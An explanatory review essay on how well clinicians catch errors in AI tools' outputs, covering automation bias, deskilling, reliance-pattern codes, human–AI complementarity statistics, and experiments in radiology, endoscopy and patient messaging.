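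Draft notes can also leave things out. Raj Ratwani directs a human factors centre at MedStar Health, a US hospital group that has evaluated AI scribes. He told a 2026 event, which Healthcare Innovation reported, that his organisation finds multiple errors in each patient encounter, including omissions of critical information. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation. But people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ therefore warns that clinicians who use scribes may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes. If so, they would also be less able to check the scribe's drafts.

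### Attention

A reviewer who is able to recognize an error may still overlook it. AHRQ explains this using older research on automation. People monitor an automated system less well when it is highly reliable, a tendency known as automation complacency. They also check an output less carefully when it confirms what they already suspected, and they think of fewer alternatives once they have seen one plausible diagnosis.

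A human check can weaken as the tool becomes more reliable, which complicates the argument that the check makes the tool safe. A radiologist who reads 40 X-rays a day with a tool that is wrong once in 20 would see two errors a day, enough to keep her suspicious. If the tool were wrong once in 1,000, she would see an error about every five working weeks, after agreeing with hundreds of correct outputs. By then she would probably be checking each output less closely than she did in her first week.

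The clinician's patients are still better off with the more accurate tool. If a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and she misses 20% of them, 10 errors remain. If it makes only one error, at most one remains, provided she doesn't overturn correct outputs. But almost all of the safety then comes from the tool, so it would be a mistake to cite her review as the reason to trust it.

In the JAMA commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that humans are prone to error and that their vigilance is too unreliable to be what keeps AI safe. They recommended designing the work to make human vigilance more effective, and did not conclude that clinicians should stop reviewing AI output. Their recommendation makes this the responsibility of whoever designs the tool and the job. The commentary does not measure how often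 clinicians miss errors.

In a simulation, Ratwani's group planted errors in AI-written drafts that primary care physicians used to answer patients' messages. Ratwani reported that 75% of the physicians missed the error. He did not blame them, and said that people in general are poor at tasks that depend on vigilance.

If the reviewer in the worked example missed 75% of the AI's 50 errors, 37 or 38 would reach patients. The check would then reduce the total number of errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than 1.3% of the correct outputs.

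The simulation doesn't establish why the physicians missed the errors. Some may have skimmed the draft, and a slower pace would help them. Others may have read every word without knowing that the draft was wrong, or without thinking to look up the one fact in the record that would have revealed the error. They would need that fact displayed next to the draft. Ratwani's explanation, that the physicians weren't vigilant enough, is plausible, but a percentage alone is consistent with both explanations.

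Physicians in real clinics also behave somewhat differently from participants in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, some of them pilots with real patients. In the pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. Because physicians ignore many drafts, fewer wrong ones may reach patients than the 75% figure suggests.

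The editing is less reassuring than it looks. Drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so some of the editing may have been shortening. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text had changed and how long the message was. By those measures, a physician who deleted two friendly paragraphs but left a wrong dose in the third could be counted as having edited the draft thoroughly.

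The simulation also needs a comparison with physicians who write without a draft, because they make mistakes too. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals rated ten replies written by GPT-3.5 and ten written by doctors. The two sets did not differ significantly in accuracy. With only ten replies of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. But if drafts contain no more errors than doctors' own replies, a poor check on the drafts need not make patients worse off than before.

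### Time and authority

Checking an AI tool's output takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. AHRQ notes that clinicians rely on automation too readily when they are under time pressure or have a heavy workload, and that they may review the output less carefully to get the promised relief from that workload.

Suppose a doctor needs four minutes to write a reply to a patient. With an AI draft, she needs one minute to skim it and press send, or three and a half minutes to compare it with the record. If her clinic expects the tool to save three minutes per message and books extra patients into that time, it has in effect decided that she will skim, even if nobody tells her to.

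Pilot studies of AI-drafted messages are consistent with this trade-off. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts made their work easier. A clinic that finds no time saving may be one where doctors are checking the drafts properly.

False alarms also take time to review. Only 12% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to review about eight alerts to find one real case. If each review took five minutes, that would be roughly 40 minutes per real case. It is sensible for a nurse with other patients to cut each review to thirty seconds, but she will sometimes miss a real case as a result.

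Clinicians usually have the formal authority to reject an AI tool's output, but they may have to justify doing so. In Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, the endocrinologist would have had to defend overriding the AI's warning, but not accepting it. Rules that require a written reason only when the clinician disagrees make agreeing easier, whether or not the AI is right.

### Skill

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with an automated aid. It can weaken the argument for a human check over a longer period than fatigue does, because even an attentive, unhurried reviewer could have lost the ability to recognise the tool's errors.

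The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises in detail. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Four centres in Poland began using such software routinely, but their endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

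The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Before the software was introduced, the 19 endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. At these rates, endoscopists would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 unaided colonoscopies.

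The result deserves attention because these were experienced endoscopists and missed adenomas matter to patients. But the study was observational and compared two periods, with no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts.

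Even if the AI caused the fall, lost skill is only one explanation. Endoscopists used to the software may search less carefully when it is off, even though they can still search well. A reminder might fix that, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The study also tested endoscopists with the software off, so it did not measure how well they noticed growths that the software failed to mark, which is what they would need to do as a check on the tool.

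Later research has not settled these questions. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other direct study of clinicians' unaided performance after AI exposure. One person did the searching and selected studies by judgement, so the review could have missed some. Sánchez treats the colonoscopy result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. A single before-and-after study justifies measuring deskilling elsewhere, but not a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

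Some clinicians doubt that losing an old skill is always a problem. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health system executive, said he once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

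Chehade's example is a good reply to nostalgia for older skills, but it doesn't support the human-check argument. Surgeons could let the older skill go because they no longer needed it as a backup, whereas a clinician who reviews AI output is the backup. If the tool becomes so good that the clinician's unaided skill no longer matters, patients may be safe, but only because the tool performs well on its own.

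New doctors may present a bigger problem than experienced ones. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asked at the same event how medical schools should train the next generation. The Polish endoscopists had learned to find adenomas before they had the software. A trainee who has always had it may never develop the skill, and a before-and-after study can't detect that because it has no earlier performance without the software to compare against.

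### What an imperfect check is still worth

Defenders of human review can accept most of this and still want a clinician to check the output. Even a reviewer who misses 75% of errors improves on the tool alone if he never overturns a correct output. In the worked example, he would prevent wrong decisions for 12 or 13 of every 1,000 patients.

The severity of the errors can also change the result. The reviewer who missed 60% of the AI's errors removed 20 of them and added 38 of his own, raising the total from 50 to 68. If the AI's errors were missed cancers and his were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would prefer his 68 errors to the AI's 50. The check reduces total harm if the errors he removes are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as those he adds. It could increase total harm if he tends to dismiss correct warnings of cancer, so a hospital needs to know which errors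 its reviewers remove and which they add.

A good reply to this defence is that, even if the review does some good, believing it is reliable leads hospitals to approve tools they would otherwise reject. A hospital might refuse to let a tool that makes 50 errors per 1,000 act alone, but buy it because doctors will review the output. If those doctors catch only a quarter of the errors, far more will reach patients than the hospital expected. Toro-Tobon objects to the clinician in the loop partly because it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

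The defence is strongest when the clinician has information that the tool lacks. Suppose an AI tool drafts a reply recommending ibuprofen to a patient with a sore knee. Her doctor remembers that ibuprofen made her stomach bleed while she was abroad, but nobody entered this in her record. The doctor doesn't need exceptional vigilance to reject the draft immediately, because she remembers the bleed. A better model working from the same record would make the same mistake.

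How often this happens depends on the job. A family doctor who has seen a patient for ten years knows a lot that never reached the record. A radiologist reading the X-ray of someone he has never met knows less of this kind. A doctor covering a message inbox for an absent colleague may know only what is in the record, which the AI has already used.

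## The eight outcomes of a joint decision, and when a pair beats both its members

Whether a doctor's check removes more errors than it adds depends partly on what she thought before she saw the AI's output. If she was already right, a wrong output can only make her decision worse, but if she was wrong, a correct output gives her a chance to fix her mistake. Researchers can separate these cases by recording the doctor's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision each time.

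### Three digits for each decision

Suppose a radiologist correctly judges a knee scan to be normal, the AI tool marks it as abnormal, and she reports it as normal anyway. The case can be coded with three digits, for the clinician's initial judgment, the AI's output and the final decision, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Her case is 101. If she had accepted the tool's answer, it would have been 100. Researchers call each of the eight possible codes a reliance pattern.

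The names below come from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* by Andrea Campagner, Federico Cabitza and Vincenzo Crupi. The last column gives their counts for a study of knee MRI scans.

| Code | What happened | Name | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the decision | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the decision was right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
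| 010 | A wrong clinician rejected correct advice | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| 011 | A wrong clinician adopted correct advice | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| 100 | A right clinician adopted wrong advice | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| 101 | A right clinician rejected wrong advice | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the decision was wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
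| 111 | Both were right, and so was the decision | Beneficial reliance | 947 |

Some of these names are confusing because most researchers use the words differently. Here, "over-reliance" means following the AI against one's own first judgement, even when that turns out well, so a corrected mistake (011) is called "beneficial over-reliance". Most researchers use over-reliance to mean accepting wrong advice and under-reliance to mean rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance in that sense is code 010, which the table lists as self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance and found that the field had not agreed on its terms or its measures. Comparing studies by these codes is therefore safer than comparing them by the names.

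The digits also don't show why an outcome occurred. A 101 may mean that the clinician caught the AI's error, but a clinician who ignores the tool will also produce a 101 every time she is right and it is wrong, and a 010 every time she is wrong and it is right. One has to look at both counts to tell whether she is catching errors or ignoring the tool.

### What it takes to beat both members

A dyad achieves complementarity when its final decisions are more accurate than the clinician alone and also more accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues worked out when this happens, using three conditions:

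- **Agreement:** when the clinician's first judgement and the AI's output are the same, the final decision is the same too. Codes 001 and 110 never occur.
- **Human correction:** when the final decision sides with the clinician against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. In codes, 101 is more frequent than 010.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision sides with the AI against the clinician's first judgement, the clinician was wrong more often than right. In codes, 011 is more frequent than 100.

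If agreement holds, the two kinds of correction are enough to guarantee complementarity. The proof is a subtraction. Let each code stand for the number of cases with that pattern, and add up the cases each party got right:

- Dyad right: 001 + 011 + 101 + 111
- Clinician right at first: 100 + 101 + 110 + 111
- AI right: 010 + 011 + 110 + 111

The dyad's total minus the clinician's is (011 − 100) + (001 − 110), because the 101 and 111 cases cancel. Under agreement the second bracket is zero, so the dyad beats the clinician exactly when 011 is larger than 100. The dyad's total minus the AI's is (101 − 010) + (001 − 110), because the 011 and 111 cases cancel. The second bracket is again zero under agreement, so the dyad beats the AI exactly when 101 is larger than 010.

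The dyad improves on the clinician only in cases where she changes her mind, and on the AI only in cases where she keeps her own answer. For the pair to beat both, she has to do each some of the time, and mostly in the right cases. Knowing which of the two is better on average won't help her much in deciding when to switch. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and others that a rule for combining human and AI answers can't generally achieve complementarity if it uses only their overall accuracies.

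Real clinicians do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, so the bracket (001 − 110) matters. If they correct shared errors at least as often as they abandon shared correct answers, the two correction conditions are still enough for the pair to beat both its members. If they abandon correct answers more often, corrections of each kind must outnumber the errors they are compared with by more than the net loss.

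The framework assumes two possible answers, such as fracture or no fracture. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with a longer list of diagnoses, the final decision can be one that neither member proposed. If a doctor suspects gout and the AI suggests infection, the disagreement might lead her to the right answer, a stress fracture. This is a 001, even though she never departed from a shared judgement. The two correction conditions are still sufficient for the dyad to outperform both members, because an extra 001 only adds to its total of correct decisions, but they are no longer necessary.

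### The knee MRI data

The MRI counts come from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with radiologists in Italy. For half of 240 scans, each radiologist recorded a diagnosis, saw the output of an AI tool, and then confirmed or changed the diagnosis. The researchers simulated the tool and set it to be right on 80% of the scans.

Of the 1,548 decisions in the table, the radiologists were right at first in 1,181 (76%), the AI was right in 1,242 (80%), and the final decision was right in 1,196 (77%). The dyad therefore got 15 more decisions right than the radiologists did at first, and 46 fewer than the AI.

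The pair met the condition for algorithmic correction but not the one for human correction. When the radiologists switched to the AI's answer, they fixed 46 mistakes and made 21. When they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. When they had agreed with the AI, they abandoned a correct answer 11 times and corrected a wrong one only once, a net loss of 10 correct decisions. The last two results account for the pair's whole deficit against the AI (202 − 238 − 10 = −46).

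Accuracy could have been much higher. At least one of the two, the radiologist or the AI, was right in 1,465 of the 1,548 cases, so settling every disagreement correctly would have raised accuracy to 95%.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied the same analysis to six more datasets, including the heart tracings (ECGs) and videos of large-bowel growths already mentioned. In the third, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. The other three came from a Europe-wide study in which 274 professionals watched short endoscopy videos and judged the risk of bleeding, inflammation in the small bowel, or the activity of ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease.

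The accuracy columns come from the published results, and the other three are calculated from the published pattern counts. "Resisted" is the share of cases in which the clinician rejected the AI's advice, out of those where the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong: 101 / (101 + 100). "Adopted" is the share in which the clinician took the advice, out of those where the clinician was wrong at first and the advice was correct: 011 / (011 + 010). The missed-error rate is the share in which the final decision was wrong, out of all cases where the AI was wrong: (000 + 100) / (000 + 001 + 100 + 101).

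| Dataset | Clinician | AI | Dyad | Resisted wrong advice | Adopted correct advice | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% | 34% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% | 71% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% | 51% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% | 61% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 78% | 34% | 37% |
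| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 90% | 81% | 14% |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 64% | 77% | 58% |

The dyad beat the unaided clinicians in all seven datasets but beat both members in only three (in bold). The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in those three datasets and less accurate in the other four.

Most of these numbers rest on fewer separate cases than the counts suggest. The X-ray result is the most impressive, with a dyad nine points better than either member, but it comes from only 288 decisions. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues report that 16 orthopaedists read the same 18 images with a tool that was 78% accurate. The tool was therefore wrong on four images, and the 14% missed-error rate depends on how easy those four were. The ECG tool was wrong on six of 20 tracings. Different cases could easily have changed either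 rate.

### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues think the four failures show a "dominance trap", in which clinicians rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it, so the dyad loses the benefit of human judgement. This reading is natural because in all four datasets the AI was the stronger member and human correction failed.

The counts in the MRI data suggest instead that clinicians still corrected the AI but seldom accepted its help. They kept the right answer in 202 of the 223 cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. In the 284 cases in which they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 46 times.

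The pattern was the same, though less extreme, in the other three failing datasets. Clinicians who were right resisted wrong advice in 71 of 83 cases with the ECGs, 410 of 485 with the bleeding videos and 336 of 397 with the inflammation videos. Clinicians who were wrong adopted correct advice in 71 of 173, 376 of 1,025 and 184 of 534 cases, in the same order. Across the four datasets, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, so it is hard to say they were deferring to the AI.

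If the radiologists had never given up a right answer for a wrong one, they would have gained 21 decisions, but the dyad would still have been 25 behind the AI. Perfect resistance to wrong advice would have closed the gap only for the inflammation dyad, which was 21 decisions short out of 4,480, and not for the ECG or bleeding dyads. If the radiologists had instead adopted correct advice in 93 of the 284 cases rather than 46, and changed nothing else, the dyad would have beaten the AI by one decision.

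The confusion probably comes from the name "human correction". The condition compares 101 with 010, so it can fail because clinicians overrule the AI too rarely when it is wrong or too often when it is right. In these data, the main problem was overruling the AI when it was right. Successful correction requires clinicians to be selective, and these radiologists were hardly selective, since they changed their first answer in only 5% of all cases.

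A better test would keep the AI equally strong and change something else. The MRI and ECG experiments varied whether clinicians saw the AI's answer before or after recording their own. Cabitza and colleagues report that when the AI's answer came first, the dyads reached 84% on the MRI scans and 82% on the ECGs, above both the clinicians and the AI. When the clinician judged first, they reached 77% and 66%. The AI's advantage was the same in both orders, so that advantage alone can't have prevented complementarity. The MRI comparison used different scans for the two orders, but the ECG readers were assigned to an order at random.

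Researchers can only fill in the three digits if the clinician commits to an answer first, and committing may make her less willing to change it. The method itself could therefore cause some of the low adoption in the table.

Part of the dominance trap still holds, because a strong AI does make complementarity harder to reach. When the AI is the stronger member, it is right in most disagreements, so a clinician who keeps her own answer equally often whether the AI is right or wrong will make the dyad perform worse than the AI alone. Clinicians adopted correct advice only about 34% of the time with both the colitis and the inflammation videos, and they resisted wrong advice somewhat less often with the colitis videos. The colitis dyad still succeeded because the clinicians were better than the AI to begin with, so their stubbornness did less harm. These data give little reason to think that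 a strong AI makes complementarity harder by making clinicians submissive.

### Beating both members while missing most of the AI's errors

A low missed-error rate does not guarantee that a dyad is more accurate than its AI, even though the rate seems a natural measure of safety for anyone who relies on a human check. The knee MRI dyad let through 103 of its AI's 306 wrong outputs (34%), while the colorectal dyad let through 1,666 of 2,865 (58%). Yet the colorectal dyad was more accurate than both its members, and the MRI dyad was less accurate than its AI.

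The explanation is in the cases where the AI was right. The MRI dyad still reached the wrong decision in 249 of 1,242 such cases (20%), compared with 424 of 7,715 (5%) for the colorectal dyad. These losses outweighed the benefit of the MRI dyad's good error-catching. The missed-error rate doesn't reflect them because it excludes every case in which the AI was right.

The rate also combines cases where the clinician was wrong from the start with cases where the clinician started out right and changed the answer. In the MRI data, the radiologist was already wrong in 82 of the 103 missed errors and abandoned a right answer in the other 21. In the colorectal data, the endoscopists were already wrong in 1,126 cases and abandoned a right answer in 540. If the clinicians had kept their first answers, the rates would have been 27% for MRI and 48% for colorectal growths. Most of the gap between the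 two dyads therefore existed before anyone saw the AI's advice, because the growths that the AI got wrong were often hard for the endoscopists too. The tasks differ too much for either rate to serve as a standard for the other.

The colorectal figure needs a further correction. The data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which tested a commercial tool that displays a diagnosis on live video and can change it from one frame to the next. Sometimes the endoscopists found the tool's overall opinion unclear or didn't notice it, and the 73% accuracy counts all of those outputs as errors. When they perceived a definite opinion, the tool was right 84.9% of the time. Roughly 1,500 of the 2,865 "wrong" outputs were therefore not wrong advice, and the missed-error rate for definite wrong advice could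 be higher or lower than 58%.

The same choice affects whether the dyad beat the AI. Reverberi and colleagues also had a program interpret the tool's display in place of the endoscopists. With the program's readings, and with unclear outputs still counted as errors, the tool reached 79.3%. The dyad's 80.2% is higher by about one point instead of seven.

The endoscopists also gave their two diagnoses at least two weeks apart, watching each video again the second time. People who judge the same video twice sometimes change their answer for no particular reason. This may explain why the colorectal data have so many cases in which the endoscopist abandoned an answer that the AI shared (245 changes from wrong to right and 173 from right to wrong). It may also explain some of the 540 decisions in which the AI appeared to mislead the endoscopist.

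Even with these reservations, the endoscopists clearly used the advice selectively. They were more likely to switch when they had been unsure of their own diagnosis and when the tool's display had seemed steady, and both signs were reasonable guides to whether the endoscopist or the tool was right. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 61% among the 11 less experienced endoscopists but by only 15% among the 10 experts. The result for "the dyad" in such a study is an average over many pairs, so even when it beats both members, some pairs may not have.

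### How common complementarity is

Three successes out of seven may be better than usual. The best-known early count is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled the results of 106 experiments from many fields. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks, such as making diagnoses and estimating house prices, could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

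*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a sharp divide that the average concealed. The combination beat the better of its two members by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the better member by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The seven clinical datasets show the same pattern.

Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents find and read the studies, extract the data, and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The successor covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and its results were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better member of the pair working alone by 0.35.

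That shortfall comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. The studies also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to results in any particular clinic, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, the old pattern appeared again with a new generation of AI and a new set of studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though they treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not an established cause.

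In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies and also concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described it as preliminary and highly uncertain, and called for trials that measure safety and errors. In one randomized simulation of primary care, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the performance of physicians with AI did not differ significantly from that of the AI alone. But the estimate was too imprecise to show which did better. It was compatible with physicians with AI having anywhere from less than half to more than three times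 the AI's odds of success.

Combining answers by formula works much better. When researchers collect human and AI judgements separately and merge them statistically, the result regularly beats both, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that pooled diagnoses from clinicians and language models were more accurate than those of either group. This suggests that humans and AI often make different mistakes, and that much of the potential benefit of combining their answers is lost when a person has to decide, case by case, whose answer to keep.

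Still, a pair can beat both its members only if they make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this complementarity, which also depends heavily on how far human and AI errors coincide. On real forecasting tasks, current models did not meet the required conditions, and prompting them to err differently from people helped little. In the clinical datasets, different mistakes made a gain possible but did not guarantee it. The MRI dyad could have reached 95% but got 77%, while the colorectal dyad, whose members shared more errors, could have reached only 87% but got 80%.

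As AI improves, a pair has less opportunity to beat both its members. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this opportunity as a range of AI ability. The AI has to be good enough to help the human, but not so good that her misuse of it takes away more than her own knowledge adds. This range narrows as the information they have overlaps more.

The more accurate the AI, the more of its correct advice a clinician has to adopt for the dyad to beat it. Suppose a clinician is right 76% of the time, as in the MRI study, and keeps her answer in 90% of the cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose also that her errors are unrelated to the AI's and that she never changes an answer they share. If the AI is 80% accurate, the dyad will beat it only if she adopts its correct advice in at least 29% of the cases where she was wrong. If the AI is 95% accurate, she needs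 to do so in 85% of them. At an adoption rate of 40%, about the highest in the four failing datasets, the dyad with the more accurate AI would be right 85% of the time. That is better than the clinician alone, but worse than if she had accepted every output.

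## How errors pass from one member to the other

In 21 of the 1,548 knee MRI decisions, a radiologist switched from the right answer to the tool's wrong one. Errors can also pass from the clinician to the tool. A doctor who types "I think this is gout, what else should I check?" gives the chatbot her guess along with the case, and the guess can change the reply. Either way, the clinician and the tool end up agreeing, which looks reassuring to anyone who later reads the record.

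### Automation bias and its neighbours

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias, or accepting an automated output too readily, involves discounting information that contradicts it. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. It is hard to recognise because several other habits can lead to the same wrong decision, such as accepting an ECG machine's printed reading of "atrial fibrillation" when the tracing is normal.

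| Term | Why the doctor goes along with the printout |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | She accepts it although the regular beats in front of her contradict it |
| Complacency | The machine has been right for months, so she has mostly stopped looking at the tracings |
| Anchoring | She starts from the printed diagnosis and moves too little away from it, settling on "possible atrial fibrillation" |
| Confirmation bias | She already suspected atrial fibrillation, so she looks no further |
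| Reasonable trust | She finds nothing in the tracing that settles the matter, and knows the machine is usually right when they disagree |

Complacency, or poor monitoring, can do harm even when the machine produces no output. In an experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, even people monitoring an unreliable system caught fewer failures than when they did the job by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

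When the answer is a number, researchers can measure anchoring by calculating the weight of advice, (final − first) / (advice − first). If a doctor puts a patient's cancer risk at 2%, sees the tool's estimate of 10% and settles on 6%, the weight is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice, and 0.54 among family doctors who estimated cancer risk with an AI. By that standard, people usually give advice too little weight, and the family doctors gave it about the right amount.

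Rosbach and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their overall performance, but experts who had been right accepted a wrong estimate at a rate of about 7% (pattern 100 in the three-digit code). Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

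Some of the 7% may be chance changes of mind rather than automation bias, as with the endoscopists who judged the same videos twice.

### What a wrong output does to the clinician's search

The clearest evidence on how readers search images comes from eye-tracking. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the eye movements of 10 experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then interpreted the same 60 with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked.

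For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the tool, or from 10 cancers found to five or six. With the tool, they also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

Readers correctly cleared more of the 14 healthy cases with the tool, however, even though it had wrongly marked every one. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did so with the tool, which displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers.

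Both changes would also appear if the readers had become less inclined to call patients back in the second round. The eye-tracking data in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) make this explanation somewhat less likely, because the readers' search changed only when the tool was wrong.

A 6% fall in fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half, so the readers probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a similar "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people followed wrong advice even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong. It also notes that people who check less, for instance by opening fewer drug references, make more of these errors. A wrong output can therefore do harm by discouraging clinicians from checking and by changing how they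 interpret what they find when they do check.

This influence on attention is useful when the tool is right. In an eye-tracking study summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas.

A chatbot can also offer a plausible explanation, such as one disease that accounts for a patient's fatigue, joint pain and rash. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which fluent explanations of wrong answers cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, but medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did.

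### Physicians given wrong advice

Physicians in other experiments were less resilient. In the best-known of these, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

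| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers therefore missed about 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the very experienced readers, who averaged over 15 years' practice, missed about 55%. The drop from the first column to the second overstates the harm, though. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the first column includes any help from correct suggestions, and some of these radiologists would have misread mammograms among the other 12 even without a wrong suggestion.

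The harm from wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested whether physicians who knew about automation bias would avoid it. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other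 half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

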